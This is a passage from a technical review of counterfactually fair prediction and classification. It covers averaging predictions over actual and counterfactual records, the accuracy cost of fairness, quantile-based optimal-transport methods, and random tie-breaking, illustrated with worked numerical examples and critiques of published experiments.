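If U is not independent of A, the average with weights π₀ and π₁ is still fair but no longer optimal. By the same argument, the optimal weights are then P(A = 0 | U = u) and P(A = 1 | U = u), which vary from person to person but are the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

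### What fairness costs

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much the expected loss rises when the best fair predictor replaces the best unconstrained one. For squared loss, the increase is

Var(A) · E[(m₁ − m₀)²], where Var(A) = π₀π₁.

For cross-entropy, the increase in loss is I(A; Y | U), the conditional mutual information between group and outcome given U. It measures how much knowing a person's group still helps predict the outcome once U is known. No fair predictor can have a smaller increase.

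Both quantities are zero if people with the same U have the same chance of success in every group. The unconstrained optimal classifier is then already fair, as in the earlier example of the insurer who uses both car colour and race. Requiring fairness worsens predictions only if group membership affects the outcome itself.

Suppose students of a certain ability graduate with probability 0.8 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, and the groups are equally large. The fair score for these students is 0.6.

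| Measure of loss | Best unconstrained prediction | Best fair prediction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| Cross-entropy, in nats | 0.587 | 0.673 | 0.086 |
| Error rate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The sizes of the groups affect both the average increase in squared loss and how that increase is distributed between the groups. If group 1 makes up only a tenth of the population, the fair score is 0.76 and the average increase falls to 0.014. The increase is below 0.002 for group 0 but 0.13 for group 1, because members of group 1 now receive a score that mostly reflects how the same students would do in group 0.

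These formulas measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased, for example because teachers graded group 1 more harshly, part of the apparent loss in accuracy occurs because the predictions no longer reproduce that bias. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites studies in which fairness constraints increased accuracy on unbiased data.

### From the fair score to a decision

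The last row of the table concerns 0–1 loss, which counts wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues do not treat this loss, so the following derivation extends their argument to it.

A fair classifier must treat everyone with the same U alike. If it accepts them, it is wrong with probability 1 − m, and if it rejects them, with probability m. The best fair classifier therefore accepts exactly when the averaged score m is at least 1/2. Drawing the label at random does not help, because the error rate would lie between these two values. If a wrongful acceptance has loss c₁ and a wrongful rejection has loss c₂, the same comparison gives a threshold of c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

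The increase in the error rate is zero wherever m₀ and m₁ lie on the same side of 1/2, since the unconstrained classifier already gives both groups the same label. Where they lie on different sides, the fair classifier has to override the preferred label of one group. Overriding it for group a costs π_a|2m_a − 1|, and the fair classifier chooses the cheaper override:

increase at u = min(π₀|2m₀ − 1|, π₁|2m₁ − 1|).

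In the example, rejecting group 0 would give a loss of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and accepting group 1 gives a loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the school accepts both groups.

The three losses can rank situations differently. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 have the same gap as 0.8 and 0.4, so averaging them again raises the squared loss by 0.04, but it doesn't raise the error rate. A designer who cares only about decisions may therefore find that fairness reduces accuracy less than the formula for probabilities suggests.

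Averaging the scores before thresholding them can give a more accurate classifier than thresholding first, although both rules are fair. Suppose that 40 per cent of people are in group 0, with a success probability of 0.95, and 60 per cent are in group 1, with a probability of 0.45. The average is 0.65, so the optimal fair classifier accepts everyone and is wrong 35 per cent of the time. If the designer instead thresholds each score and then takes a weighted vote, the larger group's result always decides the vote. The classifier then rejects everyone and is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

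### Probabilities or log-odds

Many classifiers compute the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert them to a probability p only at the end. A designer could average either quantity, and the results can lead to different decisions. Take two equally large groups and a person whose scores are 0.99 and 0.35:

| What the designer averages | Fair score | Decision at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.67 | reject |
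| Log-odds (4.60 and −0.62) | 0.88 | accept |

Each rule gives the same score in both worlds, so both rules are counterfactually fair. Only the first is optimal for cross-entropy. If the two original scores are correct, 67 per cent of people with this U succeed, so a score of 0.88 overstates their chances. Using that score adds 0.15 nats to the expected loss, on top of the 0.28 that fairness adds under either rule.

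A designer can make the same mistake without explicitly averaging log-odds. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a linear function of the inputs, so if the designer averages the actual and counterfactual inputs, including the group variable, and runs the existing model on the result, it returns the score of 0.88. Averaging inputs is sound when the designer retrains the classifier on the averages, as Zuo and colleagues do, because the new classifier can learn the right probabilities.

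### Errors in the counterfactual features

In practice, the designer can only estimate the counterfactual features. Zhou and colleagues assume that the estimate is always within ε of the truth and that the classifier's score changes by at most L per unit change in the features. The total effect of the averaged score is then at most Lε.

The bound follows from comparing the two averages term by term. When the procedure starts from the actual record, it uses that record exactly and estimates the counterfactual one, and vice versa. In each term, one average therefore uses the correct record and the other uses an estimate, so the classifier's outputs differ by at most Lε. Since the weights sum to one, the averages also differ by at most Lε. The argument does not assume that the classifier is accurate.

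For an optimal classifier, they also bound the additional loss compared with the best fair predictor:

- For squared loss, it is at most Var(A)·L²ε² + 2Var(A)·Lε·E|m₁ − m₀|.
- For cross-entropy, it is at most Lε, where L now limits how fast the log-odds change.

Suppose the score rises by at most 0.02 per test point and the estimated counterfactual results are off by at most 3 points. The total effect is then at most 0.06. With equal groups and an average gap of 0.4 between m₀ and m₁, the additional squared loss is at most 0.013, about a third of the 0.04 that exact fairness adds.

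None of these bounds applies to labels, because a label jumps at the threshold and so has no finite L. The bound on scores can still limit the flip rate indirectly. The proof limits the gap for every person, not just on average, so the stronger of the two earlier bounds applies. If the density of scores is at most M, the fraction of labels that flip is at most 2MLε. For M = 2 and Lε = 0.06, that is up to 24 per cent, so a total effect that looks small can leave about a quarter of decisions without any guarantee.

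The bound also does not apply to classifiers whose scores jump, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. In a decision tree, two almost identical records can fall on different sides of a split and receive very different scores.

### Synthetic classification tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested averaging on two synthetic classification tasks. In both, U follows a standard normal distribution and X = 2A + U. The log-odds of a positive outcome are X + U plus random noise in the "linear" task and X³ + U plus noise in the "cubic" one. X is continuous and the model is invertible, so both assumptions hold.

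If the groups in the linear task are equally large, the best unconstrained classifier accepts members of group 0 with U ≥ 0 and members of group 1 with U ≥ −1. About 34 per cent of people have U between these limits and would receive a different label in the other group. The best fair classifier accepts everyone with U ≥ −0.5, so fairness should raise the error rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

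With the true counterfactuals, averaging had a total effect of zero. Zhou and colleagues take its lower error, mentioned in the previous section, as confirmation of their theorem. But averaging and a classifier trained on U have the same optimum, so the advantage must come from the nearest-neighbour learner used in the main experiments. This learner scores a person by the share of positive outcomes among the most similar training examples, five by default. Averaging two such scores uses ten examples, which probably reduces the noise. Averaging also had the lower error with small neural networks, where combining two predictions may have a similar effect.

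They then added random errors to the counterfactual features and to U. When the errors had a mean of zero, averaging the predictions remained the fairest and most accurate of the fair methods at every noise level. When the errors had a small constant bias of 0.001 and little variation, the classifiers based on U and on averaged features were fairer than averaging the predictions, but less accurate. A constant error in U is the same for the actual and the counterfactual person, so a classifier based on U still makes the same prediction for both. Averaging the predictions uses one correct record and one shifted record, and the person's actual group determines which one is shifted.

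A version that replaces the trained classifier with a formula for the outcome probability was much less sensitive to these errors, and the bias did not affect it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the classifier not having been trained on estimated counterfactual records. Another reason is probably that the formula is smooth. In the linear task, its probability changes by at most 0.5 per unit of X, so a bias of 0.001 can change the score by at most 0.0005, whereas the score from a five-nearest-neighbour classifier can change only in steps of 0.2.

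The formula is not quite the optimal classifier, because it leaves out the noise in the log-odds. When the other terms sum to 2, it gives a probability of 0.88, but the true value is 0.84.

### Training on copied records

To prepare the classifier for estimated counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues add a copy of each training record with the estimated counterfactual features, the opposite group and the original outcome. They call this counterfactual risk minimisation. In the main text's formula, the copies keep their original group, but the proof and the experiments use the opposite group, as the method requires.

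Keeping the original outcome makes the classifier fair, even though the person might have had a different outcome in the other group. For a given U, the enlarged data contain each of the two records with outcomes from both groups, in proportion to the groups' sizes. If the counterfactuals are correct, the best score for either record is therefore already m, so averaging doesn't change it.

The tests of the combined method used semi-synthetic versions of two real data sets. A neural network trained on the real data generated artificial people and their true counterfactuals, which were withheld from the fair methods. The first test used the law school data with gender as the sensitive attribute, and the combined method had a lower error than the U-based and averaged-feature methods at any given total effect. Like the original law school experiment, this test is a regression, so it is not evidence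 about classifiers.

The second test, which used the Adult data and a neural-network classifier, showed a similar pattern. The network that generated the data also used the outcome to infer U, while the network that estimated the counterfactuals did not. The method therefore worked even though its causal model differed from the one used to generate the data. The experiment measured only changes in scores, so the method's effect on decisions is unknown.

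### An independent comparison

Guldogan and colleagues included averaging in their tests of prediction sets, and its accuracy there was no better than that of other fair methods:

| Classifier | Accuracy, ten synthetic classes | Accuracy, 28 professions |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Trained on U only | 0.589 | not tested |
| Trained on averaged features | 0.589 | 0.799 |
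| Averaged predictions | 0.571 | 0.795 |

The difference in the synthetic task is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, while the difference for professions is small but consistent. All these classifiers are linear, and if a linear model fits the true probabilities poorly, its errors carry over to the averaged score and the optimality theorem no longer applies. A classifier trained directly on fair inputs can at least find the best linear fit on those inputs. With noisy counterfactuals, training on averaged features also gave more stable prediction sets than averaging predictions, with a disparity of 0.209 instead of 0.263 in the synthetic task. The theorem is therefore not a sufficient reason to prefer averaging predictions, and a designer who can retrain should compare both approaches on the task.

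### Averaging over the group label

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2023), in *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a related adjustment with two rounds of averaging. The first round keeps the features fixed and averages the classifier's scores over the group label:

g(x) = π₀φ(x, 0) + π₁φ(x, 1).

The second adjustment averages g over the person's actual and counterfactual features, which gives π₀g(x₀) + π₁g(x₁). An earlier version, *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019), describes the two adjustments as equal opportunity and affirmative action. The 2023 version calls the corresponding criteria equal counterfactual opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

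*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) uses only the first kind of averaging, with equal weights, and presents it as an approximation to counterfactual fairness that needs no causal model. It defines a classifier as fair if φ(x, 0) = φ(x, 1), which leaves out the effect of group membership on the features.

The test example with X = 70 − 8A + U shows how the three rules differ. Suppose the chance of graduating depends only on ability and equals 1/(1 + e^(−U/4)), and the groups are equally large. A student with U = 4 scores 74 in group 0 and 66 in group 1, but has a 0.73 chance of graduating in both, so an optimal classifier is already counterfactually fair. However, it would give 0.95 to a member of group 1 who scored 74 and 0.27 to a member of group 0 who scored 66, because the same score indicates a different ability in each group.

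| Rule | Student's score in group 0 | Student's score in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Average over both records, each with its own group | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Average over the group label only | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Both rounds of averaging | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Averaging over the label alone makes a fair classifier unfair, because the classifier can no longer account for the 8-point disadvantage. Arévalo and Oliva report that their method reduced the gap between groups' acceptance rates by up to 38 per cent on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data, with accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. These results concern group parity, and a classifier could achieve them while treating individuals less fairly than before.

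The rule of Wang and colleagues restores fairness in the second round, but its score of 0.67 is too low because two of the four predictions in the average are for students of other abilities. The two-round rule agrees with the optimal one if the classifier adds a term for the group to a term for the features, as a linear regression does, or if group membership does not affect the features. Zhou and colleagues note that the optimality results of Wang and colleagues assume the second condition, which removes most of the problem that counterfactual fairness addresses.

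### What fails when features are discrete

Averaging still works when the outcome is discrete, since the proof uses the probability of the outcome. Discrete features are a problem because the designer can no longer recover U from the record, and both fairness and optimality depend on recovering it.

The pass-mark example under monotonicity shows the consequences. As before, 60 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1 pass, the chance of graduating is 1 − U, and the groups are equally large. A designer could average over all possible counterfactuals, weighted by their probabilities, or use only the most likely one:

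| Record | Original score | Average over all possible counterfactuals | Average with the most likely counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, pass | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Group 0, fail | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group 1, pass | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Group 1, fail | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Total effect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Labels that flip at threshold 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Neither version changes any decision. The last column is also misleading in an audit. A student's most likely counterfactual result is the same as their actual result, so an auditor who used the same shortcut would find a total effect of zero and miss the 20 per cent of students who pass only in group 0.

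The formulas for how much fairness increases error fail here too. The outcome depends only on U, so I(A; Y | U) is zero, which suggests that fairness does not increase error. But under monotonicity, as shown earlier, an exactly fair classifier given only the record cannot use the test result. Its error rate is 50 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a classifier that admits everyone who passed.

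Zhou and colleagues expect that invertibility need not hold exactly in practice, as long as X carries a lot of information about U within each group. Their semi-synthetic experiments, which relax invertibility, give this some support. A record with many detailed features may meet this weaker condition, but a few coarse categories will not.

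## Equalising score distributions by optimal transport

Averaging a person's predictions in the two worlds requires the person to have exactly one counterfactual record. The regression method of Generali Lince and colleagues does not have this requirement, though it still needs X and A to determine U. It re-samples the noise in a student's coursework, so each student has many possible counterfactual records. The method therefore matches students across groups by their ability and by their rank among students of equal ability.

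### Comparing real people of equal ability

In this setting, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to conditional demographic parity. Re-sampling gives a person the features of a random member of group a′ with the same ability u, so the counterfactual prediction has the same distribution as the predictions for real members of group a′ with ability u. Counterfactual fairness requires this distribution to be the same for every group.

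If U is known, this equivalence lets a designer compare groups of real people without simulating records. The proof does not require predictions to be numbers. Generali Lince and colleagues extend the proof to randomised predictors by redrawing the predictor's own random number. For a yes-or-no classifier, the criterion is that people of equal ability are accepted at the same rate in every group.

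### The quantile formula

Let φ(x, a) be the best unconstrained prediction, and πₛ the share of the population in group s. Among people with ability u in group a, let Fₐ(t | u) be the share whose prediction is at most t. Let Qₛ(r | u) be the prediction at rank r in group s, so that a share r of the people with ability u in that group have predictions no higher than this. The best fair prediction takes two steps:

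1. Find the person's rank within their own group and ability level: r = Fₐ(φ(x, a) | u).
2. Average the predictions at that rank over the groups: m(r | u) = Σₛ πₛ Qₛ(r | u).

Suppose that the groups are equally large and that, at one level of ability, predicted grades are spread evenly between 3.0 and 3.4 in group 0 and between 2.4 and 3.2 in group 1. A student in group 1 with a predicted grade of 3.0 outranks 75 per cent of comparable students in that group. The prediction at the same rank in group 0 is 3.3, so the fair prediction is 3.15. A student in group 0 with a predicted grade of 3.3 also gets 3.15.

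The formula comes from optimal transport. A fair predictor must give both groups the same distribution of predictions at each ability, and every change to φ adds the square of that change to the expected loss. The cheapest way to turn one distribution of numbers into another preserves ranks. Its cost is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, where Q_μ and Q_ν give the values of the two distributions at each rank:

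W₂²(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(r) − Q_ν(r))² dr.

The best common distribution, called the Wasserstein barycentre, minimises the weighted sum of these squared distances to the groups' distributions. For real numbers, its value at each rank is the weighted average in step 2. Generali Lince and colleagues measure unfairness as the minimum sum, averaged over all abilities. The unfairness of φ is also the amount by which exact fairness raises the squared loss. In the example, it is 0.043 at this level of ability.

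In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) had derived the same formula for plain demographic parity, with people ranked within their whole group. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) restates that result in terms of transport maps.

As the noise shrinks, the predictions for people of ability u in group s approach a single value φ(xₛ, s). Every rank then has this value, and the formula becomes Σₛ πₛφ(xₛ, s), the weighted average of actual and counterfactual predictions from the previous section. With two groups, the increase in loss at ability u becomes π₀π₁(φ(x₁, 1) − φ(x₀, 0))², as before. The quantile formula extends averaging to people with more than one counterfactual record.

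A designer who finds exact fairness too costly can mix the two predictors:

√α · φ(x, a) + (1 − √α) · m(r | u), with α between 0 and 1.

The mixture has α times the unfairness of φ, and its increase in loss is (1 − √α)² times the increase under exact fairness. No predictor with equally low unfairness has a smaller loss. With equal weights, α is 0.25, so a quarter of the unfairness remains and the loss rises by a quarter as much as it would under exact fairness.

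### Estimating the formula from data

If ability is continuous, hardly any two people have exactly the same u. Generali Lince and colleagues therefore divide the range of U into J intervals of equal width and treat everyone in an interval as having the same u. Within each interval and group, they use half of the sample to estimate ranks and the other half to estimate the predictions at each rank. The procedure works with any trained predictor and requires only a sample of people with known X, A and U, without their outcomes.

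Wide intervals group people of different abilities, which causes an error proportional to 1/J. Narrow intervals contain few people, which causes a sampling error proportional to √(J/n), where n is the sample size. The two errors balance when J grows roughly as n^(1/3). With high probability, unfairness is then at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3), so halving the bound takes about eight times as many people. The extra squared loss compared with the exact formula shrinks at the same rate.

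The theorem assumes that predictions lie in a bounded range and that their distribution has no atoms at any ability. It also assumes that the share of predictions below any given value changes by at most Λ per unit of U.

The constant in the bound is large. With predictions between −1 and 1, two equal groups, U between 0 and 1, and Λ = 1, the bound is about 56(log n / n)^(1/3). Unfairness cannot exceed 1 in this setting, so the bound is uninformative for samples smaller than about 2.6 million people. In simulations, however, unfairness fell below 0.00001 with about 2,000 people. The theorem is therefore useful for judging how quickly unfairness falls as the sample grows, but not for choosing a sample size.

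Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−1/3) for the mean squared distance from the best fair predictor. In the hard cases, predictions form two separate clusters. At every ability, one group is split evenly between the clusters, while the other group's split varies slightly around one half as ability changes. A method that misjudges one of these small variations puts a few people in the wrong cluster, and each of them adds a fixed amount to the squared error. Classifier scores often form clusters too, so there is little reason to expect a faster rate for them without further assumptions.

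### Synthetic data and law students

In the synthetic test, X is U + e in group 1 and −U + e in group 0, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and e is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The outcome Y is X plus a very small error.

| Predictor | Error (RMSE) | Unfairness at equal U | Unfairness between whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.006 | 0.330 | 0.243 |
| Uses U only | 0.642 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
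| Plain demographic parity | 0.495 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Conditional method | 0.585 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

High values of X indicate high ability in group 1 but low ability in group 0. Plain parity ranks people within their whole group, so it matches the ablest members of one group with the least able of the other. But at a fixed U, the two groups' distributions differ only by a shift, and averaging their quantiles leaves exactly e as the fair prediction. The remaining error is ±U, with a root mean square of 0.577, close to the measured 0.585. A predictor that uses only U also loses e. The designers of the test chose a large e to expose this loss, so the size of the advantage has little bearing on real data.

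For the law school data, the target is again the first-year grade, and the two groups are Black and White students. All values are relative to an unconstrained predictor. The paper infers ability in three ways: with the 2017 causal model, a variational autoencoder, and a "fair" autoencoder whose training penalises differences in the distribution of U between the two groups.

| Source of U | Predictor | Error | Unfairness at equal U | Unfairness between whole groups |
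|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 causal model | Uses U only | 1.086 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| | Plain parity | 1.052 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| | Conditional method | 1.054 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder | Uses U only | 1.003 | 0.347 | 0.687 |
| | Plain parity | 1.024 | 15.485 | 0.004 |
| | Conditional method | 1.003 | 0.290 | 0.716 |
| Fair autoencoder | Uses U only | 1.038 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| | Plain parity | 1.024 | 0.432 | 0.004 |
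| | Conditional method | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

With the causal model, the conditional method removes 99 per cent of the unfairness and raises the error by 5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the predictor that uses only U. The ordinary autoencoder's U contains much information about race, so students with the same inferred U differ in actual ability between groups, and the conditional method leaves 72 per cent of the unfairness between whole groups. Its low error with this autoencoder is therefore partly due to leakage.

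Data on crime rates in American communities show the same pattern. With the ordinary autoencoder, the conditional method had a relative error of 1.106, and 6.5 per cent of the unfairness remained. The fair autoencoder reduced the unfairness to practically zero but raised the relative error to 1.324.

The law school figures have a further weakness. When Generali Lince and colleagues infer ability with the 2017 causal model, they condition on the first-year grade, the quantity they want to predict. A school doesn't know that grade when it admits students, so the test cannot show how well the method would work at admission. All the outcomes in these experiments are continuous, and none of the experiments reports labels.

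### Which steps carry over to labels

The quantile formula was derived for squared loss, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers. For a given ability u and a given distribution of outputs shared by all groups, assigning higher outputs to people with higher scores within each group never increases the expected loss, whether that is squared loss, cross-entropy or the error rate. A best fair rule can therefore give everyone at rank r the same output, whatever their group. Their average probability of success is m(r | u). As in the previous section, this average is their best common score under squared loss and cross-entropy, and accepting them exactly when it is at least 1/2 minimises errors.

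One can again choose the best rule separately for each u, which determines the classifier's form when the designer knows the true scores and distributions.

Part of the statistical guarantee also carries over. To bound the unfairness of predicted grades, Generali Lince and colleagues first bound the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions. For a classifier, that gap is the largest difference in acceptance rates over all possible thresholds. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the largest errors in the estimated cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores within an interval. If scores have no atoms, the steps of their proof imply that, at any ability in the interval,

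difference in acceptance rates ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + 2Λ/J.

With 20,000 people in two equal groups, U between 0 and 1, and Λ = 1, the paper's rule gives 19 intervals. That leaves about 263 people per group in each interval for estimating ranks. The bound for one interval is then about 29 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The actual difference will usually be smaller, but a school that wants to guarantee a difference of at most a few points needs far more data.

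The scores of a classifier such as a decision tree may not be smooth in U, because they may jump at certain abilities. A single jump affects only the interval that contains it. Many jumps, or jumps at abilities that many people share, would invalidate the bound more widely. If U takes only a few values, the designer can treat each value as its own cell and does not need smoothness.

### Tied scores and the need for a lottery

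The remaining assumption, that scores have no atoms, often fails for classifiers. A decision tree gives everyone in the same leaf the same score, and a model whose only inputs are a few categorical features can produce only a few different scores.

Consider applicants of one ability level in two equally large groups. Every score is either 0.9 or 0.3, and these are the true probabilities of success. In group 0, 70 per cent of these applicants score 0.9, compared with 40 per cent in group 1. The two groups' scores at each rank, counted from the bottom, and their averages are:

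| Rank | Group 0 | Group 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 30 to 60% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 60 to 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The threshold on the average is 0.5, so a fair classifier should accept everyone above the 30th percentile. In group 0, these are exactly the applicants who score 0.9. In group 1, they include half of the applicants who score 0.3. Because those applicants all have the same score, the classifier has to select half of them at random.

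| Rule | Accepted in group 0 | Accepted in group 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone who scores 0.9 | 70% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Quantile formula without a lottery | 70% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Best fair rule without a lottery | 100% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Best fair rule with a lottery | 70% | 70% | 0.75 |

The second row shows the result of applying the formula mechanically. In group 1, 60 per cent of applicants score at most 0.3, so the formula gives all of them a rank of 60 per cent and an average of 0.6, and they are accepted. The 30-percentage-point gap between the groups remains but now favours group 1.

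A deterministic rule that uses only the score and the group can accept 0, 30, 70 or 100 per cent of group 0 and 0, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of group 1. The groups can therefore have equal acceptance rates only at 0 or 100 per cent, and accepting everyone is more accurate. The lottery raises accuracy from 0.63 to 0.75.

The best common rate is 70 per cent. Accepting an applicant with a score of 0.9 instead of rejecting them raises expected accuracy by 0.8, and accepting one with a score of 0.3 lowers it by 0.4. Between rates of 40 and 70 per cent, each additional pair of applicants is a high scorer from group 0 and a low scorer from group 1, so accepting both raises expected accuracy. Above 70 per cent, both are low scorers, so accepting them lowers it.

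Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to every prediction, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001, so people with the same prediction are ranked by chance. Their guarantee for plain parity therefore holds for any predictor and any distribution of the data. The expected largest difference between two groups' cumulative distributions is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. For N = 10,000, this bound is 0.06. Breaking ties the same way within one ability level would produce the lottery in the last row.

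The lottery has a moral drawback that accuracy does not measure. Two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions, and in this case every applicant whose decision depends on chance belongs to group 1. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would accept 40 per cent of each group, and the lottery would apply to the high scorers in group 0 instead. Ties are harmless only in special cases, for example when everyone of the same ability and group has the same score, as in the model without noise. The average is then the same at every rank, so no lottery is needed.

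### Partial fairness can leave every label unchanged

*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) mixes the original score with the fully averaged one, as in the relaxation for regression. The aim is a score that stays fair at whatever threshold a user later chooses. Unfairness is measured as the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, averaged over all thresholds. Under plain parity, giving the averaged score a weight of λ reduces this measure by the fraction λ. The theory assumes that no single score has positive probability.

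At a single threshold, the gap in acceptance rates can shrink much less evenly as λ increases. In the worked case with random tie-breaking, the low scorers in group 1 who win the lottery receive a mixed score of 0.3 + 0.3λ. At λ = 0.5 their score is 0.45, still below the threshold of 0.5. The average difference in acceptance rates over all thresholds has halved, from 0.18 to 0.09, but the classifier makes the same decisions as before. The labels change only when λ reaches 2/3, when the gap drops from 30 points straight to zero. On the squared measure of Generali Lince and colleagues, a designer would have to remove about 89 per cent of the unfairness in the scores before any label changed.

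A designer who wants partially fair labels should therefore adjust the lottery itself. Accepting a quarter of group 1's low scorers instead of half would reduce the gap to 15 points and give an accuracy of 0.78, midway between the unconstrained rule and the fair one.

### What researchers have proved for plain demographic parity

In *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) prove the link between regression and classification when A is available and the fairness criterion is plain parity. If each group's scores have a continuous distribution on an interval, the most accurate fair classifier accepts everyone whose fair regression score is at least 1/2. It accepts the same top share of each group, which usually means different thresholds on the original scores. In one of their illustrations, the unconstrained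 classifier rejects 30 per cent of one group and 76 per cent of the other. The fair one rejects 53 per cent of each, with thresholds on the original scores of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second.

They also give an exact formula for the loss of accuracy. If φ is the true probability of success and m is the fair score, fairness reduces accuracy by

E|φ − 1/2| − E|m − 1/2|,

which is at most the square root of the unfairness of φ. With random tie-breaking, the formula also gives the right answer in the worked case: 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06, the difference between 0.81 and 0.75. The upper bound is looser there, at 0.16.

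The result extends to measures such as the F₁-score, which combines the share of accepted people who succeed with the share of successful people the classifier accepts. The designer uses the same fair score, but with a threshold that depends on the data. If the worked case were the whole population, that threshold would be 0.41 and the classifier's decisions would not change.

#### Several classes

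With more than two classes, each score is a list of probabilities, and people no longer have a natural rank. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, solve this problem for plain parity with any number of groups and classes. They write each label as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. Assigning a label to a person whose true probabilities are p is wrong with a probability equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between p and this list. The smallest error rate of any fair classifier is therefore

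min over q of Σₐ (πₐ/2) · W₁(μₐ, q).

Here μₐ is the distribution of probability lists in group a, q is a common distribution over the labels, and W₁ is the smallest average change, measured as a sum of absolute differences, needed to turn one distribution into the other. This is again a barycentre problem, but q may contain only labels, and differences are absolute instead of squared. In the worked case, the best q has an acceptance rate of 70 per cent, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.25.

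The optimal matching may assign different labels to people with the same probabilities, so the classifier chooses their labels at random. This is why the theorem permits atoms. If the true distribution of a trained model's scores in each group is known, the resulting classifier is fair even if the scores estimate the probabilities inaccurately. Inaccurate scores increase only the error rate, by at most the average sum of absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities.

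#### When the classifier may not use A

If a law forbids a school to use group membership in its decisions, the school cannot rank an applicant within their own group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study this situation for two groups and plain parity. They find that thresholding the best fair regression gives the best fair classifiers only under nestedness, the condition that anyone the best fair classifier rejects at one threshold is also rejected at every higher threshold.

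The condition can fail because the optimal classifier indirectly guesses the group. With two groups, it accepts a person with features x if

P(Y = 1 | X = x) ≥ t + κ(t)Δ(x),

where Δ(x) measures how strongly the features indicate one group and not the other, and κ(t) is the correction that parity requires at threshold t. Suppose that κ is 0.2 at t = 0.5 and zero at t = 0.6. An applicant with Δ = 1 and a success probability of 0.65 faces a cut-off of 0.7 in the first case, and is rejected, but a cut-off of 0.6 in the second, and is accepted. No single score with a rising threshold can reproduce these decisions. If the classifier may use A, the problem does not arise under plain parity, since a higher threshold only shortens the list of accepted ranks in each group.

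Excluding A can also make decisions depend on features that indicate group membership but are irrelevant to the outcome, and a stronger applicant may then lose to a weaker one from the same group. The conditional method uses A to recover U from the record, so without A a school could apply it only if the features alone revealed U.

### What a theorem for counterfactually fair classifiers would need

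A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no published version of the conditional method for classifiers. The form of the best classifier follows from the argument about ranks, but a designer works with estimated scores, a limited sample and an inferred U. A complete theorem would have to bound both unfairness and the loss of accuracy under these conditions.

Ties can be broken at random, as Chzhen and colleagues do, and the same method could be applied within each interval of U. The proof would then have to treat the tie-breaking as part of the classifier, and the guarantee would cover acceptance probabilities rather than individual decisions. The distribution of scores after tie-breaking would also have to vary smoothly with U.

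Accuracy depends on how many people have an averaged score near the threshold. Gaucher and colleagues show that, for a fair classifier, the accuracy lost by changing a person's optimal label is twice the distance between the person's score and their group's cut-off. Errors close to the cut-off therefore reduce accuracy only slightly. If estimates are off by at most δ, and the share of people within δ of the cut-off is at most a constant times δ, the loss is of order δ². Large clusters of scores near the cut-off violate this condition, and the loss is then of the larger order δ. A misjudged average score need not make the classifier unfair, because it changes the acceptance rate in all groups together, but errors in the ranks do, since they can affect one group alone.

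Sparse cells are a more practical obstacle. With 19 intervals and 20,000 people, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population has about 53 members per interval, and half of them are used to estimate ranks. The theorem for regression assumes a single latent variable. Three latent variables with 19 intervals each would give 6,859 cells per group, with an average of between one and two people per cell even if the groups were equally large. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, study classifiers that choose at random among several thresholds in each group to satisfy group-level criteria. They warn that estimates of the optimal thresholds are sensitive to noise and that, in small samples, no solution may satisfy the constraints. Splitting each group further by ability would make both problems worse.

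For several classes, one could solve the problem of Xian and colleagues separately in each interval of U. The quantile formula and its guarantees would not apply, because they depend on ranking people by a single number. One would need to prove that the optimal matching changes little between neighbouring abilities and that a designer can estimate it from the few people in each interval. With ten classes, the distribution to estimate in each cell has nine dimensions, so the n^(−1/3) rate for a single score is unlikely to hold without further assumptions.

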